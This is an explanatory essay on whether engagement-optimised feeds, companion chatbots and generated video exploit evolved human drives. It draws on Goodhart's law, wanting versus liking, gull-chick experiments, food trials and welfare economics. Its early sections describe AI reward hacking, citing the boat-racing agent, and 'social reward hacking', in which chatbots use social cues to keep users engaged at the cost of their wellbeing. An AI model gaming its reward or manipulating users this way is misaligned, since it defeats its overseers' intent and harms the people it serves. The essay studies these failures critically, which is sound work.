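# Do AI-optimised consumer products exploit human motivation?

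## What does it mean for a product to exploit human motivation?

Social media feeds, companion chatbots and AI-generated video are consumer products that run on machine learning, which is software that adjusts itself to score better on some measure. Very often it measures how much people use the product, such as how long they watch, how many messages they send or whether they come back the next day. Critics say that a product built this way ends up exploiting its users. People have drives, such as those for sweet food, company or approval, that once led them fairly reliably towards things that helped them survive. The critics argue that the software learns to trigger these drives without providing those things. Some of them work on AI safety, where a similar fault in AI systems is called reward hacking.

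### The products, and what it means to optimise them

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders the items accordingly. It picks the next video on YouTube and the next post on Facebook. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people use, or companies sell, as a friend, partner or confidant. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about such chatbots and found ten recurring roles, including soulmate, philosopher and coach. Character.AI reported 20,000 queries a second in 2024, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*). Generated entertainment, the newest of these product types, is video, images, stories or games that an AI model makes, sometimes for a single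 user.

Engagement is the recorded use of any of these products, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. To optimise a product for engagement, a company picks a measure, such as minutes watched, and trains a model to predict it for everything the product could show. The company shows the user whatever has the highest prediction, records what the user does, and feeds the record back into the model. A chatbot's model produces replies instead of ranking videos, and the developer can adjust it towards replies that users rate highly or that keep them talking. This feedback loop works even if nobody intends harm or knows why a particular item holds people's attention.

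Suppose a feed can show one of two ten-minute videos (the numbers are invented). One is a compilation of strangers shouting at each other in car parks. People watch it for nine minutes on average and, when asked the next day how glad they are to have seen it, give it an average of 3 out of 10. The other shows how to fix a bicycle brake. People watch it for five minutes on average, leave once they have what they came for, and give it an average of 8 the next day. A system that maximises watch time shows everybody the shouting video. The software is working correctly, but it has no data on the ratings.

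If the company collected ratings, it could rank videos by minutes watched plus some weight *w* times the rating. The shouting video would then score 9 + 3*w* and the brake video 5 + 8*w*, so the brake video would rank higher if *w* were above 0.8. Somebody would have to choose *w*, and a higher *w* would mean fewer minutes watched.

Watch time can still be a useful measure. If the choices also include a badly recorded lecture that people abandon after one minute and rate at 2, replacing it with the brake video raises both watch time and the rating. Watch time rises while the rating falls only at the next step, when the shouting video replaces the brake video.

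### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that guides a learner without achieving what the measure is meant to stand for. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an AI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, defines reward hacking more formally as behaviour that maximises expected reward under the objective an engineer specified but departs from what the engineer informally intended. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do it more often.

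The power-ups were a proxy, a signal that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from Hanoi, where the colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902 to get rid of rats. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but soon tailless rats were running about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people had begun farming rats.

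John and colleagues explain that proxies are rarely avoidable. Someone pursuing a complicated goal usually can't observe it directly or foresee every consequence of an action, but must still rank the options on one scale to choose between them. John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises whenever rewards follow the proxy and the proxy can be raised without advancing the goal. This pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A firm that pays its sales staff by the number of calls will lose money if the calls get too short, so its managers have a reason to notice. The paper's examples include social media, where the goal might be entertainment and the proxy is clicks and time on the platform.

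How much harm comes from optimising a proxy hard is partly a mathematical question. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. In a feed, *M* might be minutes watched, *G* the worth of the video to the viewer, and *ξ* everything else that keeps a person watching. If *ξ* follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. If *ξ* follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of *G*, enormous discrepancies are more common than enormously valuable videos. *M* and *G* are then negatively correlated among the items with the highest *M*, so maximising the measure harms the goal. The effect in a feed therefore depends a lot on how often videos hold people for reasons unrelated to their worth, which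 can only be found by measurement.

### Evolved rewards, wanting and liking

People also rely on proxies. An evolved reward proxy is a feeling or drive that tracked survival and reproduction in ancestral conditions. Sweetness is the clearest example. Receptors in the mouth bind to sugar, and the resulting taste is a rough estimate of how nourishing the food is. John and colleagues note that aspartame, an artificial sweetener, binds to the same receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks nutrition. Approval seems to work in a similar way. According to Kirk and colleagues, the brain's reward system responds similarly to material rewards and to learning that other people like or understand us.

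*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that wanting a reward, the drive to seek it, is distinct from liking it, the pleasure of having it. Researchers long equated reward with pleasure and thought the brain chemical dopamine carried it, but experiments on rats suggest that dopamine drives wanting instead. Berridge's early experiments measured liking by the rats' facial expressions, since rats, much like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still made the normal liking face when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food but did not make them like it more.

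The split between wanting and liking also appears in people. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed at the same high level. In a separate experiment, cocaine users could press a button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

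This matters for engagement because clicks and minutes record what people pursue. They are evidence of wanting, and of liking only when the two go together. However, the drug findings are not enough to show that the two separate when people use phones. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction in vulnerable people, and they estimate that even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try it become addicted. They now extend the theory to some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. The experiments show that wanting and liking can separate, but not how often this happens during ordinary scrolling.

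### Where the comparison comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, made an early version of the argument in a 2007 essay on superstimuli. A superstimulus, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, is an exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Yudkowsky's example was a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. He described its taste in the language of machine learning, as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". He also discussed video games, some of whose players had died after days without rest. He argued that a studio whose game is slightly more addictive than a rival's may take many of the rival's customers, so studios have an incentive to keep adding temptation even after players start to suffer.

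The passage about the candy bar now appears in the *Superstimuli* entry of the Alignment Forum's reference wiki for AI alignment researchers. The entry links to Goodhart's law and to wireheading, in which a learner directly stimulates its own reward signal. Others reached similar ideas without drawing on AI research. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) describes marketing as a form of mimicry that hijacks human instincts for profit. A blog post, *The age of superstimuli* (2018), proposes seeing people as "primates constantly faced with superstimuli", but only as one lens among several, each misleading in some ways.

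Alignment writers also made the comparison in reverse, using people and animals to explain machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates how a learner can game its reward with experiments from the 1950s in which rats stimulated their own brains, some for 24 hours without a break. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the YouTube and Facebook feeds as an example of proxy gaming that has already happened.

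In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that social media feeds "are an example of misaligned AI" and keep people scrolling by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". A few months later, in a post about OpenAI's video app, Sora, he promised to help users reach their long-term goals, and added that the app would also serve someone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry". Chatbots have drawn the same charge. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for when an AI uses social cues to serve its short-term objective at the expense of the user's well-being. *Falling In Love With AI* (2026), a blog post, groups romantic chatbots with gambling, recreational drugs and "ridiculously delicious foods".

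The number of people who have made the comparison is some reason to take it seriously, but it is weak evidence that the comparison is right, because most of these texts argue from the similarity without testing it on users.

### The claim in five premises

A product exploits a human motivation when its maker optimises it for behaviour driven by that motivation, beyond the point where the behaviour reflects what the person needs or would endorse, and this leaves the person worse off. Concluding that such exploitation is a problem for society requires five further premises.

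1. Evolved reward proxies can part from what people need, or from their reflective preferences, meaning what they would choose for themselves after thinking it over. Sugar and drugs already make this hard to deny in general. The open part is whether it holds for videos and conversation, and how strongly.
2. Firms optimise against behaviour that those proxies drive. A company that ranked only by next-day ratings, or by whether customers renew a yearly subscription, would be doing something milder.
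3. Optimisation pushes products to where drive and need part. This doesn't follow from the first two. If the most engaging items are mostly also the most valuable ones, as with the lecture and the brake video, harder optimisation helps users.
4. Users end up worse off. An hour of shouting in car parks may be a poor hour and do no lasting harm. The comparison has to be with what the person would otherwise have done, which may have been worse television.
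5. This happens across populations, and individuals cannot easily escape it alone. Otherwise the problem belongs to a vulnerable minority, or to people who could simply delete the app.

The full claim is true only if all five steps hold. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the full claim about a one in three chance. The steps aren't independent, since evidence that a product makes people worse off is also evidence that its optimisation went wrong somewhere, but the calculation shows that a claim can be plausible at each step and still be doubtful overall.

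### Where the analogy with AI training is loose

The boat did the hacking itself, finding the circle of power-ups and raising its own score. When a feed holds someone for three hours, the person's drives act as the reward, but other people's software has searched for what triggers them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four ways a proxy can fail. Two of them together fit this case better than the boat example does: extremal failure, where the link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, and adversarial failure, where an outside party games the proxy.

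It also matters whose goal goes unmet. OpenAI wanted the boat to race, but nobody designed people, and few of them regard reproductive success as the point of their lives. Someone who drinks diet cola is fooling a receptor on purpose, which John and colleagues count as a person using a proxy failure for their own ends. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi called Altman's example of feeds helpful for showing what "aligned" means, since the feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them but not to the user's longer-term interests.

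People have many drives, whereas the boat had one score. Someone watching car-park arguments also gets hungry, bored, tired and perhaps a bit ashamed, and any of these can end the session. The difference is real but may be smaller than it looks. Some neuroscientists whom John and colleagues cite describe the dopamine signal as a single running estimate of value that the brain combines from many inputs. If they are right, the brain compares the drives on one scale when a person chooses, and a strong enough pull from one could outweigh the rest.

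People also learn from more than immediate reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the boat points, and the boat cannot regret the result. A person can notice on Sunday night that an app has taken up the weekend, then move it off the home screen or ask a friend to change the password. John and colleagues point out that most people restrain impulses of this kind every day. But research on wanting shows that a person can learn that something gives little pleasure and still want it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on self-restraint.

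Users can also leave a product, whereas an AI system in training cannot leave the training run. A company whose product makes its customers miserable may therefore lose them to another. How much this protects users depends on how hard it is to leave. Someone who gives up a shouting video loses nothing, but a student who gives up the app where their whole class arranges to meet loses a good deal, even if they would rather that none of the class used it.

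## Do people prefer exaggerated stimuli to natural ones?

The oldest evidence for the first premise, that a drive can diverge from the need it evolved to serve, comes from birds and fish. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who won a Nobel prize for studying animal behaviour, did much of this work. Writers on junk food and social media often apply his findings on gulls directly to people, but people learn far more of their preferences than newly hatched chicks do.

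### Gull chicks, model beaks and giant eggs

An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent brings up food for them. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes an early test by the ornithologist Goethe, who showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks that came from an incubator and had never seen a gull also preferred the red patch. Goethe noticed that chicks also pecked at cherries and red rubber soles.

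Tinbergen's team showed gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and recorded how much they pecked. Some unnatural models, such as those with a long, narrow beak, drew more pecks than a normal head. The most effective object, which Tinbergen and Perdeck described in 1950, was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, a doctoral thesis on a related species, Ross-Smith (2009) points out that it is odd for chicks to peck faster at a rod that looks hardly anything like a parent's beak. Chicks depend entirely on their parents for food, so one would expect natural selection to have tuned them to the real beak.

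Adult gulls make a similar mistake with eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, decorated about two hundred fake eggs, made others that were square or gigantic, and took them to a gull colony to see which ones a bird would roll back into its nest. The gulls preferred green models and liked red ones least, while odd shapes such as cylinders put them off less than one might expect. Among models between half and twice the normal length, they were more likely to retrieve the larger ones. They also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest models.

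Tinbergen gives another example, besides fear, of a second drive limiting the first. Herring gulls throw red objects out of their nests, for reasons he could not explain. When he offered a gull a wooden egg of the right shape, painted bright red, the bird repeatedly began to sit down on it, then stopped and pecked at it. If the urge to sit remained stronger for long enough, the bird settled, because it could no longer see the colour and the egg felt right.

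None of these animals lost much by its mistake, because the experimenter took the model away again. *Families on the spot (2009)* describes a case closer to exploitation. In pairs of yellow-legged gulls, researchers painted a larger red spot on one bird's beak, and its partner doubled its effort in feeding the chicks. The size and colour of the spot tend to reflect a gull's condition, so the spot serves as a proxy for the quality of a mate. The paint enlarged the spot without improving the mate, so the partner's extra effort was a response to a misleading signal.

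### What the original gull data showed

The first results of Tinbergen's classic gull-chick experiment did not show what textbooks said they did. Tinbergen left his data sheets at Leiden University, where the biologist Carel ten Cate later compared them with the published accounts. According to a summary of ten Cate's essay, reprinted by his former student Machteld (2013), Tinbergen's descriptions of when and how he did the experiment, and of what he found, departed further from the data with each retelling.

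In the original data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at the one with the red patch. Tinbergen later thought the chicks had lost interest in the red-patched model because he had shown it more often than any other, so he adjusted the figures. He went on to describe an experiment in which each model was shown equally often, but he had never carried it out.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, carried out both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, red again failed to come first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess was therefore about right, though he had no business reporting it as a result.

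This replication concerns the natural red patch, so it does not directly support the more famous claim about the red rod, which rests on other work. Ross-Smith studied the response to the rod in lesser black-backed gulls, and cites similar preferences in chicks of three species whose adults have no red spot. The replication also found that chicks responded much less to even a preferred stimulus when they saw it too often, so a single strong stimulus may not hold an animal's attention for long. This is much less of a problem for a feed that changes the video every few seconds than for a cardboard beak.

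### Why exaggeration works

One explanation for this preference is that natural selection never acted against it, because selection can only shape responses to things that animals meet. If herring gulls never encounter an egg twice the normal size, a rule such as "prefer the bigger egg" does them no harm, and it may help them to choose an egg over a pebble. Their preference for giant eggs shows only when somebody makes one. Ross-Smith describes computer models of simple neural networks in which biases of this kind appear without serving any purpose.

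The other main explanation is peak shift, in which an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and that a similar one does not. When later shown a range of stimuli, the animal responds most strongly to one beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. A common account is that the animal's tendencies to respond to the rewarded stimulus and to hold back from the unrewarded one both extend to similar stimuli, and that its response to each stimulus depends on the first tendency minus the second. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a 5 cm circle and nothing for pecking at a 4 cm circle. The calculation below uses invented strengths for the two tendencies.

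| Circle | Learned attraction | Learned avoidance | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 cm | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 cm | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 cm | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Attraction is strongest to the 5 cm circle, which was rewarded with grain. The 6 cm circle still gets the strongest overall response, because it is similar enough to the rewarded circle to keep most of that attraction but different enough from the unrewarded one to cause little avoidance. The response falls again at 7 cm, so the preference for exaggeration has a limit.

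Some researchers regard peak shift and supernormal responses as the same phenomenon. Ross-Smith places them on a continuum according to how much they depend on experience. A chick that pecks at the red rod on its first day has had no training, so peak shift in the strict sense can't explain the gull results. Peak shift is probably the more important of the two for people, because it allows learned tastes, like inborn ones, to favour exaggerated stimuli.

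Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that chicks crouching in the nest see the parent's beak from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith found little support for this in her own experiments. She did find some evidence that the rod appeals to a food preference, because chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped, like the rod. If so, the rod may be less an exaggerated beak than an ordinary sign of food. She could not rule out that the response is a by-product of the chick's nervous system.

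Experience can also make an animal harder to fool. Tinbergen reports that male cichlid fish reared alone would court very simple models, even a silvery ball. Males raised with other fish would court only live females, not models, however realistic. Both groups still fought crude models of a rival, so experience had made courtship more selective but not fighting. Anyone who argues from gull chicks to adult humans therefore has to say whether experience makes the human response more selective, as it did with courtship, or leaves it unchanged, as it did with fighting.

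### Trials of ultra-processed food

The best human evidence on engineered consumer products comes from food. Researchers can randomly assign people to different diets and weigh what they eat, whereas comparable experiments on friendship or entertainment are much harder. The trials compare ultra-processed foods, industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals, with foods that manufacturers have altered little. Most use the NOVA classification, which sorts foods by how heavily they have been processed.

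Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the best-known trial in 2019. Twenty adults of stable weight lived on a hospital research ward, where they spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* explains that the meals offered on the two diets had the same calories, energy density, sugar, fibre and salt, and that participants rated the diets equally pleasant.

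Participants ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet, although they rated the two equally. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of such trials, reports that they gained 0.9 kg during two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg during two weeks on the other. If people eat an extra 500 kilocalories a day of food that they like no better, their intake no longer matches their enjoyment or their needs, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking.

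The result has other possible explanations. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, with no rise in protein, so people may have kept eating until they had enough protein. They would then have been meeting a real need with food that had less protein per calorie. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* objects that the diets differed in much besides processing; for example, one included ravioli and the other baked cod. The trial was also short and had no break between the diets.

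Later trials agree on the direction more than on the size:

- In a Japanese trial nine overweight men ate 813.5 kilocalories a day more on ultra-processed food and gained 1.1 kg more. Each diet lasted only a week, the men knew which one they were on, and the diets differed considerably in fibre. With nine people, the figure is not worth much beyond its sign.
- *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a trial of 55 adults in England who ate each diet for eight weeks, with both diets designed to meet official healthy-eating advice. Participants lost weight on both, 2.06 per cent on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food.
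- Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men each diet for three weeks at home and found no significant difference in calories eaten. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* notes that the trial had no objective check on whether the men kept to the diets.

The English trial is the most informative of these for the argument about products. Its participants all got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food already, yet on average they lost weight on an ultra-processed diet designed to a healthy standard. So ultra-processed food does not force people to overeat, and the maker's aim in choosing the recipes seems to matter a good deal.

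A food can also increase consumption without being more attractive than its rivals, if people eat it quickly. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* describes a trial that compared a diet of foods people eat quickly with a diet of foods they eat slowly. Both diets drew about 95 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food. Eating speed affected how much people ate, and the effect lasted through the two weeks. This mechanism is different from a supernormal taste. People may eat more soft food because they can swallow it quickly, before they feel full.

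*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* re-examined the meals in Hall's trial and found that people were sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, which counts against the older view that they eat the same amount however many calories the food contains. Together, the trials make the first premise fairly secure for food. But according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, they had roughly 10 to 55 participants each and lasted at most eight weeks, so they don't show how much of the effect would last through a year of ordinary life.

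### How people learn from rewards, and from likes

Videos and messages contain no calories, so the case for them runs through learning. Psychologists describe reward learning with a simple rule. A person has an expectation *V* of how rewarding some action will be. They act, receive a reward *r*, and compare the two. The difference is the reward prediction error, written *δ*:

*δ* = *r* − *V*

They then move the expectation part of the way towards what happened:

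new *V* = *V* + *αδ*

The learning rate *α* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single experience shifts the expectation. If someone with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 10 likes for a photograph and gets 30, the prediction error is 30 − 10 = 20 and the new expectation is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. If the next photograph gets only 10 likes, the error is 10 − 14 = −4 and the person is mildly disappointed, even though 10 likes would have met the old expectation.

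Some evidence from the brain supports the rule. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly (matching a positive error), stopped reacting to the juice once a signal reliably predicted it (zero error), and fell below their normal rate when the predicted juice failed to come (a negative error). The rule also explains why a learner soon stops learning from a steady reward, while an unpredictable one keeps producing errors. The rule applies whether or not the learning is beneficial, so a child learning which teacher gives helpful answers follows the same rule as a gambler.

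Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post in the way that such a learner would. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. Their model comes from work on animals that press a lever for food, where the question is how long the animal waits between presses. Waiting has a cost, because the animal forgoes rewards in the meantime, and hurrying has a cost in effort. In its simplest form, with a wait of length *τ*, an average reward rate *R* and an effort cost *C*, the total cost is

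*C*/*τ* + *Rτ*

This is smallest when *τ* = √(*C*/*R*). If *C* is 4, the best wait is two days when likes come in at 1 unit a day, and one day when they come in at 4 units a day. The prediction is that people post sooner when likes have been coming in faster, and the records broadly fitted it.

Posting records alone could be misleading, since a person on holiday might both post more often and get more likes. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment with 176 people in which they controlled the likes, and people again posted sooner when they received likes at a higher rate. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2024) applied a similar model to Instagram data and found that adolescents responded more strongly to likes than adults did.

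These studies are good evidence that likes act as rewards and shape behaviour, but much weaker evidence for a split between drive and need. A baker who starts work earlier when customers buy more bread would fit the same curve, though the baker's motivation has not been hijacked. To show a split, a study would have to find people posting more for likes that no longer brought them the friendship or standing that approval used to signal. The studies also concern posting, whereas people spend most of their time on a feed watching.

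### What brain scans of recommended video can show

In *Viewing personalized video clips recommended by TikTok activates default mode network and ventral tegmental area*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2021) scanned people's brains while they watched short videos. Some were clips that the app's recommender had picked for them personally, and others were the general sort that it shows to new users. The personalised clips produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, a small region deep in the brain that contains many dopamine cells. They also produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that tend to be active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander.

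The comparison shows that personalisation changes activity in the viewer's brain, including in a region involved in reward. News coverage of such findings often goes further and treats the activity as a sign of addiction or manipulation. But activity in a region is strong evidence of a state of mind only if the region is much less active in other states. Suppose the region is active during 80 per cent of videos that exploit the viewer and 60 per cent of videos that the viewer is glad to have seen. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely should, on seeing the activity, raise the chance of exploitation from 50 to about 57 per cent. These figures are invented, but a region that responds to food, money and praise is bound to respond to many worthwhile videos too.

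The study also didn't test whether recommended video draws a stronger response than a conversation with a friend or a walk by the sea, because both kinds of clip came from the same app. It shows that the recommender's choices match the viewer better than generic ones do, but a helpful recommender would achieve that too.

### Is there a human version of the red rod?

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard, argued for a general audience that people respond to many exaggerated stimuli. Her 2007 book *Waistland* presents junk food as an exaggeration of the salt, sugar and fat that people crave, and television as an exaggeration of laughter, smiling faces and sudden action. *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) extends the idea to romance, nurturing young and defending territory. Her argument has the advantage of explaining many different products with one mechanism that biologists have demonstrated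 in animals.

"Stronger than the natural stimulus" has a clear meaning for a gull chick but often has none for a person. The chick's natural stimulus is a parent's beak, and researchers can measure its response by counting pecks. A television comedy has no such clear counterpart. It could stand in for an evening with funny friends or for a village storyteller, and many people would prefer the friends. Learned tastes are even harder to compare with a natural stimulus. Children generally dislike bitter drinks, and many of them grow up to want strong coffee every morning, but espresso is not an exaggerated version of a drink that people evolved to like.

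Costa and Corazza compared 776 painted portraits with photographs and found that the painters had made eyes and lips larger and rounder. Ross-Smith cites their work as a human case of supernormal preference, but this uses the term too loosely. The comparison measures what painters did, and painters follow fashions and please patrons. It does not measure whether viewers respond more to the enlarged features than to real faces.

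Yong and Kanazawa argue more broadly, in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, that technology keeps over-stimulating evolved drives, creating problems that call for more technology. They define a good match between a technology and human nature as one that solves an old problem without causing a new one. By this standard a supermarket is a mismatch because it leads some people to overeat, even though it keeps many others from going hungry. The definition is so strict that it almost guarantees mismatches will be common, and it is little help in judging whether a given product does more harm than good.

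Peak shift partly answers the objection about learned tastes, because the stimulus is exaggerated relative to a person's own experience, not to an ancestral baseline. Someone who has learned to tell funny clips from dull ones by their faster cuts may respond most to a clip with faster cuts than any they have found funny. An experimenter could test this by varying the cutting speed and recording both how long people watch and how funny they find each clip.

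The first premise can also be tested without reference to the red rod. Hall and colleagues compared two diets that people eat today and measured what participants ate and how their weight changed, so they didn't need to find the natural counterpart of packaged ravioli. The same design would work for video if researchers assigned two feeds at random and recorded something viewers need or value as well as the minutes they spent watching.

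## Who decides whether a drive has been exploited or served?

Whether a feed has hacked somebody's drives depends on what those drives were supposed to achieve. For AI systems the answer is fairly clear, since Kirk and colleagues use the objectives of the system's human operators as the standard. If a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up, its owner can object. A person has no operator, so the missed goal has to come from somewhere else. It could be evolutionary fitness (success in leaving descendants), the person's reflective preferences, or their wellbeing (how well their life goes for them). The choice matters even in everyday cases.

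| Case | Fitness | Reflective preferences | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Missed | Served | Usually served |
| Diet drink | Missed, since the sweetness brings no energy | Served, if the person wants the taste without the sugar | Served, unless the drink harms health |
| Gripping novel | Missed | Usually served, even at the cost of a night's sleep | Usually served |
| Slot machine | Missed | Served for a tourist who budgets £20, missed for someone gambling the rent | Much the same |
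| Chatbot that comforts a housebound person | Missed | Depends on what the person would choose if they had alternatives | Disputed |

### Why fitness is the wrong standard

The sex drive evolved because it led to children. Contraception lets people act on the drive without having children, so if the goal is fitness, it is about as clear a case of reward hacking as there is. Yet people use it deliberately and are generally glad to have it. A man whose goal was fitness would donate sperm as often as he could, but hardly anyone thinks a man's life is worse because he doesn't.

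The "aim" of evolution is only a figure of speech, and people owe evolution nothing for having produced them. An app that tricked couples into having more children than they wanted would also wrongly pass a fitness test. All five cases in the table fail that test, so it can't distinguish a novel from a slot machine. Fitness still helps explain why people have a drive and what sort of imitation will trigger it.

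### The economist's case for trusting choices

Many economists would judge by what people choose. Older economic models started with a preference, such as one for pleasure, and derived choices from it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the doctrine of revealed preference starts with choices and treats a preference as only a formal summary of them. To infer welfare from choices, economists add premises that Bernheim, an economist, sets out: each person is the best judge of their own wellbeing, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements, and people seek to benefit themselves when they choose. Economists can then judge whether someone is better off with a salad than a sandwich by asking which that person would pick. By the same reasoning, if millions of people open a feed every day when they could do something else, it must be worth something to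 them.

This argument is a useful check on what people say about themselves. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes people who say they want independent bookshops in town but order their books online until the shops close. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender commented on the online essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If recommending what they say they want makes more of them cancel, the engineer asked, does that mean their true preference is not to have Netflix? The engineer added that Netflix has a financial reason to maximise subscriptions, not viewing. Subscriptions seem better evidence of value than viewing time, since paying every month takes more of a decision than letting the next episode start.

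Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that researchers working on recommender systems rely on this kind of reasoning without defending it. These researchers commonly say that their systems find good items for users by estimating their preferences, but most have no clear theory of which preferences bear on welfare.

### What choices leave out

Even perfectly rational choices can't show by themselves what makes people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove this by letting happiness depend on the options available as well as on the one chosen. Write *h*(*x* | *X*) for how happy someone is with option *x* when the available options are *X*. Their example is candy and an apple, but a feed and a book work just as well:

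*h*(book | {book}) > *h*(feed | {feed, book}) > *h*(book | {feed, book})

Someone like this picks the feed whenever it is available, because reading with the phone in reach means resisting it all evening. They would be happiest if the feed were not available. An economist who saw only that they chose the feed over reading would conclude that removing it would hurt them.

The economist could offer users a way to block the feed and see whether they take it. Some would. Others might feel humiliated by locking a temptation away and never do it, even though they would be happier if somebody else did it for them. No amount of choice data alone can rule this out. Kőszegi and Rabin still think choices are powerful evidence, and they regard the extra assumptions economists need as harmless in most cases. They advise worrying only where there is a specific reason for doubt, but a product designed to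 be hard to put down seems to give one.

People also choose by mistake. In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas inside, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. Her choice of box doesn't deserve the deference that her taste in fruit does. Opening an app is a bit like choosing a closed box, and regret is informative when it shows that the person misjudged the contents, for example by expecting to spend ten minutes and spending two hours. But Bernheim denies that economic research has ever shown people to like something "too much". If somebody knows exactly how an evening of car-park arguments will feel and chooses it anyway, an economist has no grounds for calling the choice a mistake.

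A person may like a product and still wish they had different tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they didn't, and a righteous pleasure is something they like and are happy to like. Watch time doesn't distinguish between the two. Economists have measured related self-control problems in phone use. A person's choice to use an app also doesn't show whether they would prefer that nobody used it.

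### Is the reflective self a better judge?

One alternative is to ask people what they prefer on reflection, but their answers can be snobbish. Stafford contrasts his "pretentious blathering" about music with his listening history. In another comment on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a reader warns that a recommender trained on considered judgements might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" and lead people to stop using it. The reader thought this would probably be a loss, since most people they knew either liked these products or didn't mind them.

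Reflective preferences can also be unstable. Bernheim doubts that people have a ready-made ranking of their options. Someone who is worried about money, pleased about work and itching from a mosquito bite has no overall sensation of wellbeing to report. They have to weigh these feelings when asked, and the weights depend on what is on their mind. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat odd choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the "true" preferences behind them. A user may want to be rid of an app on Sunday night and be grateful for it on a delayed train on Monday. Splitting the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one doesn't settle which to trust.

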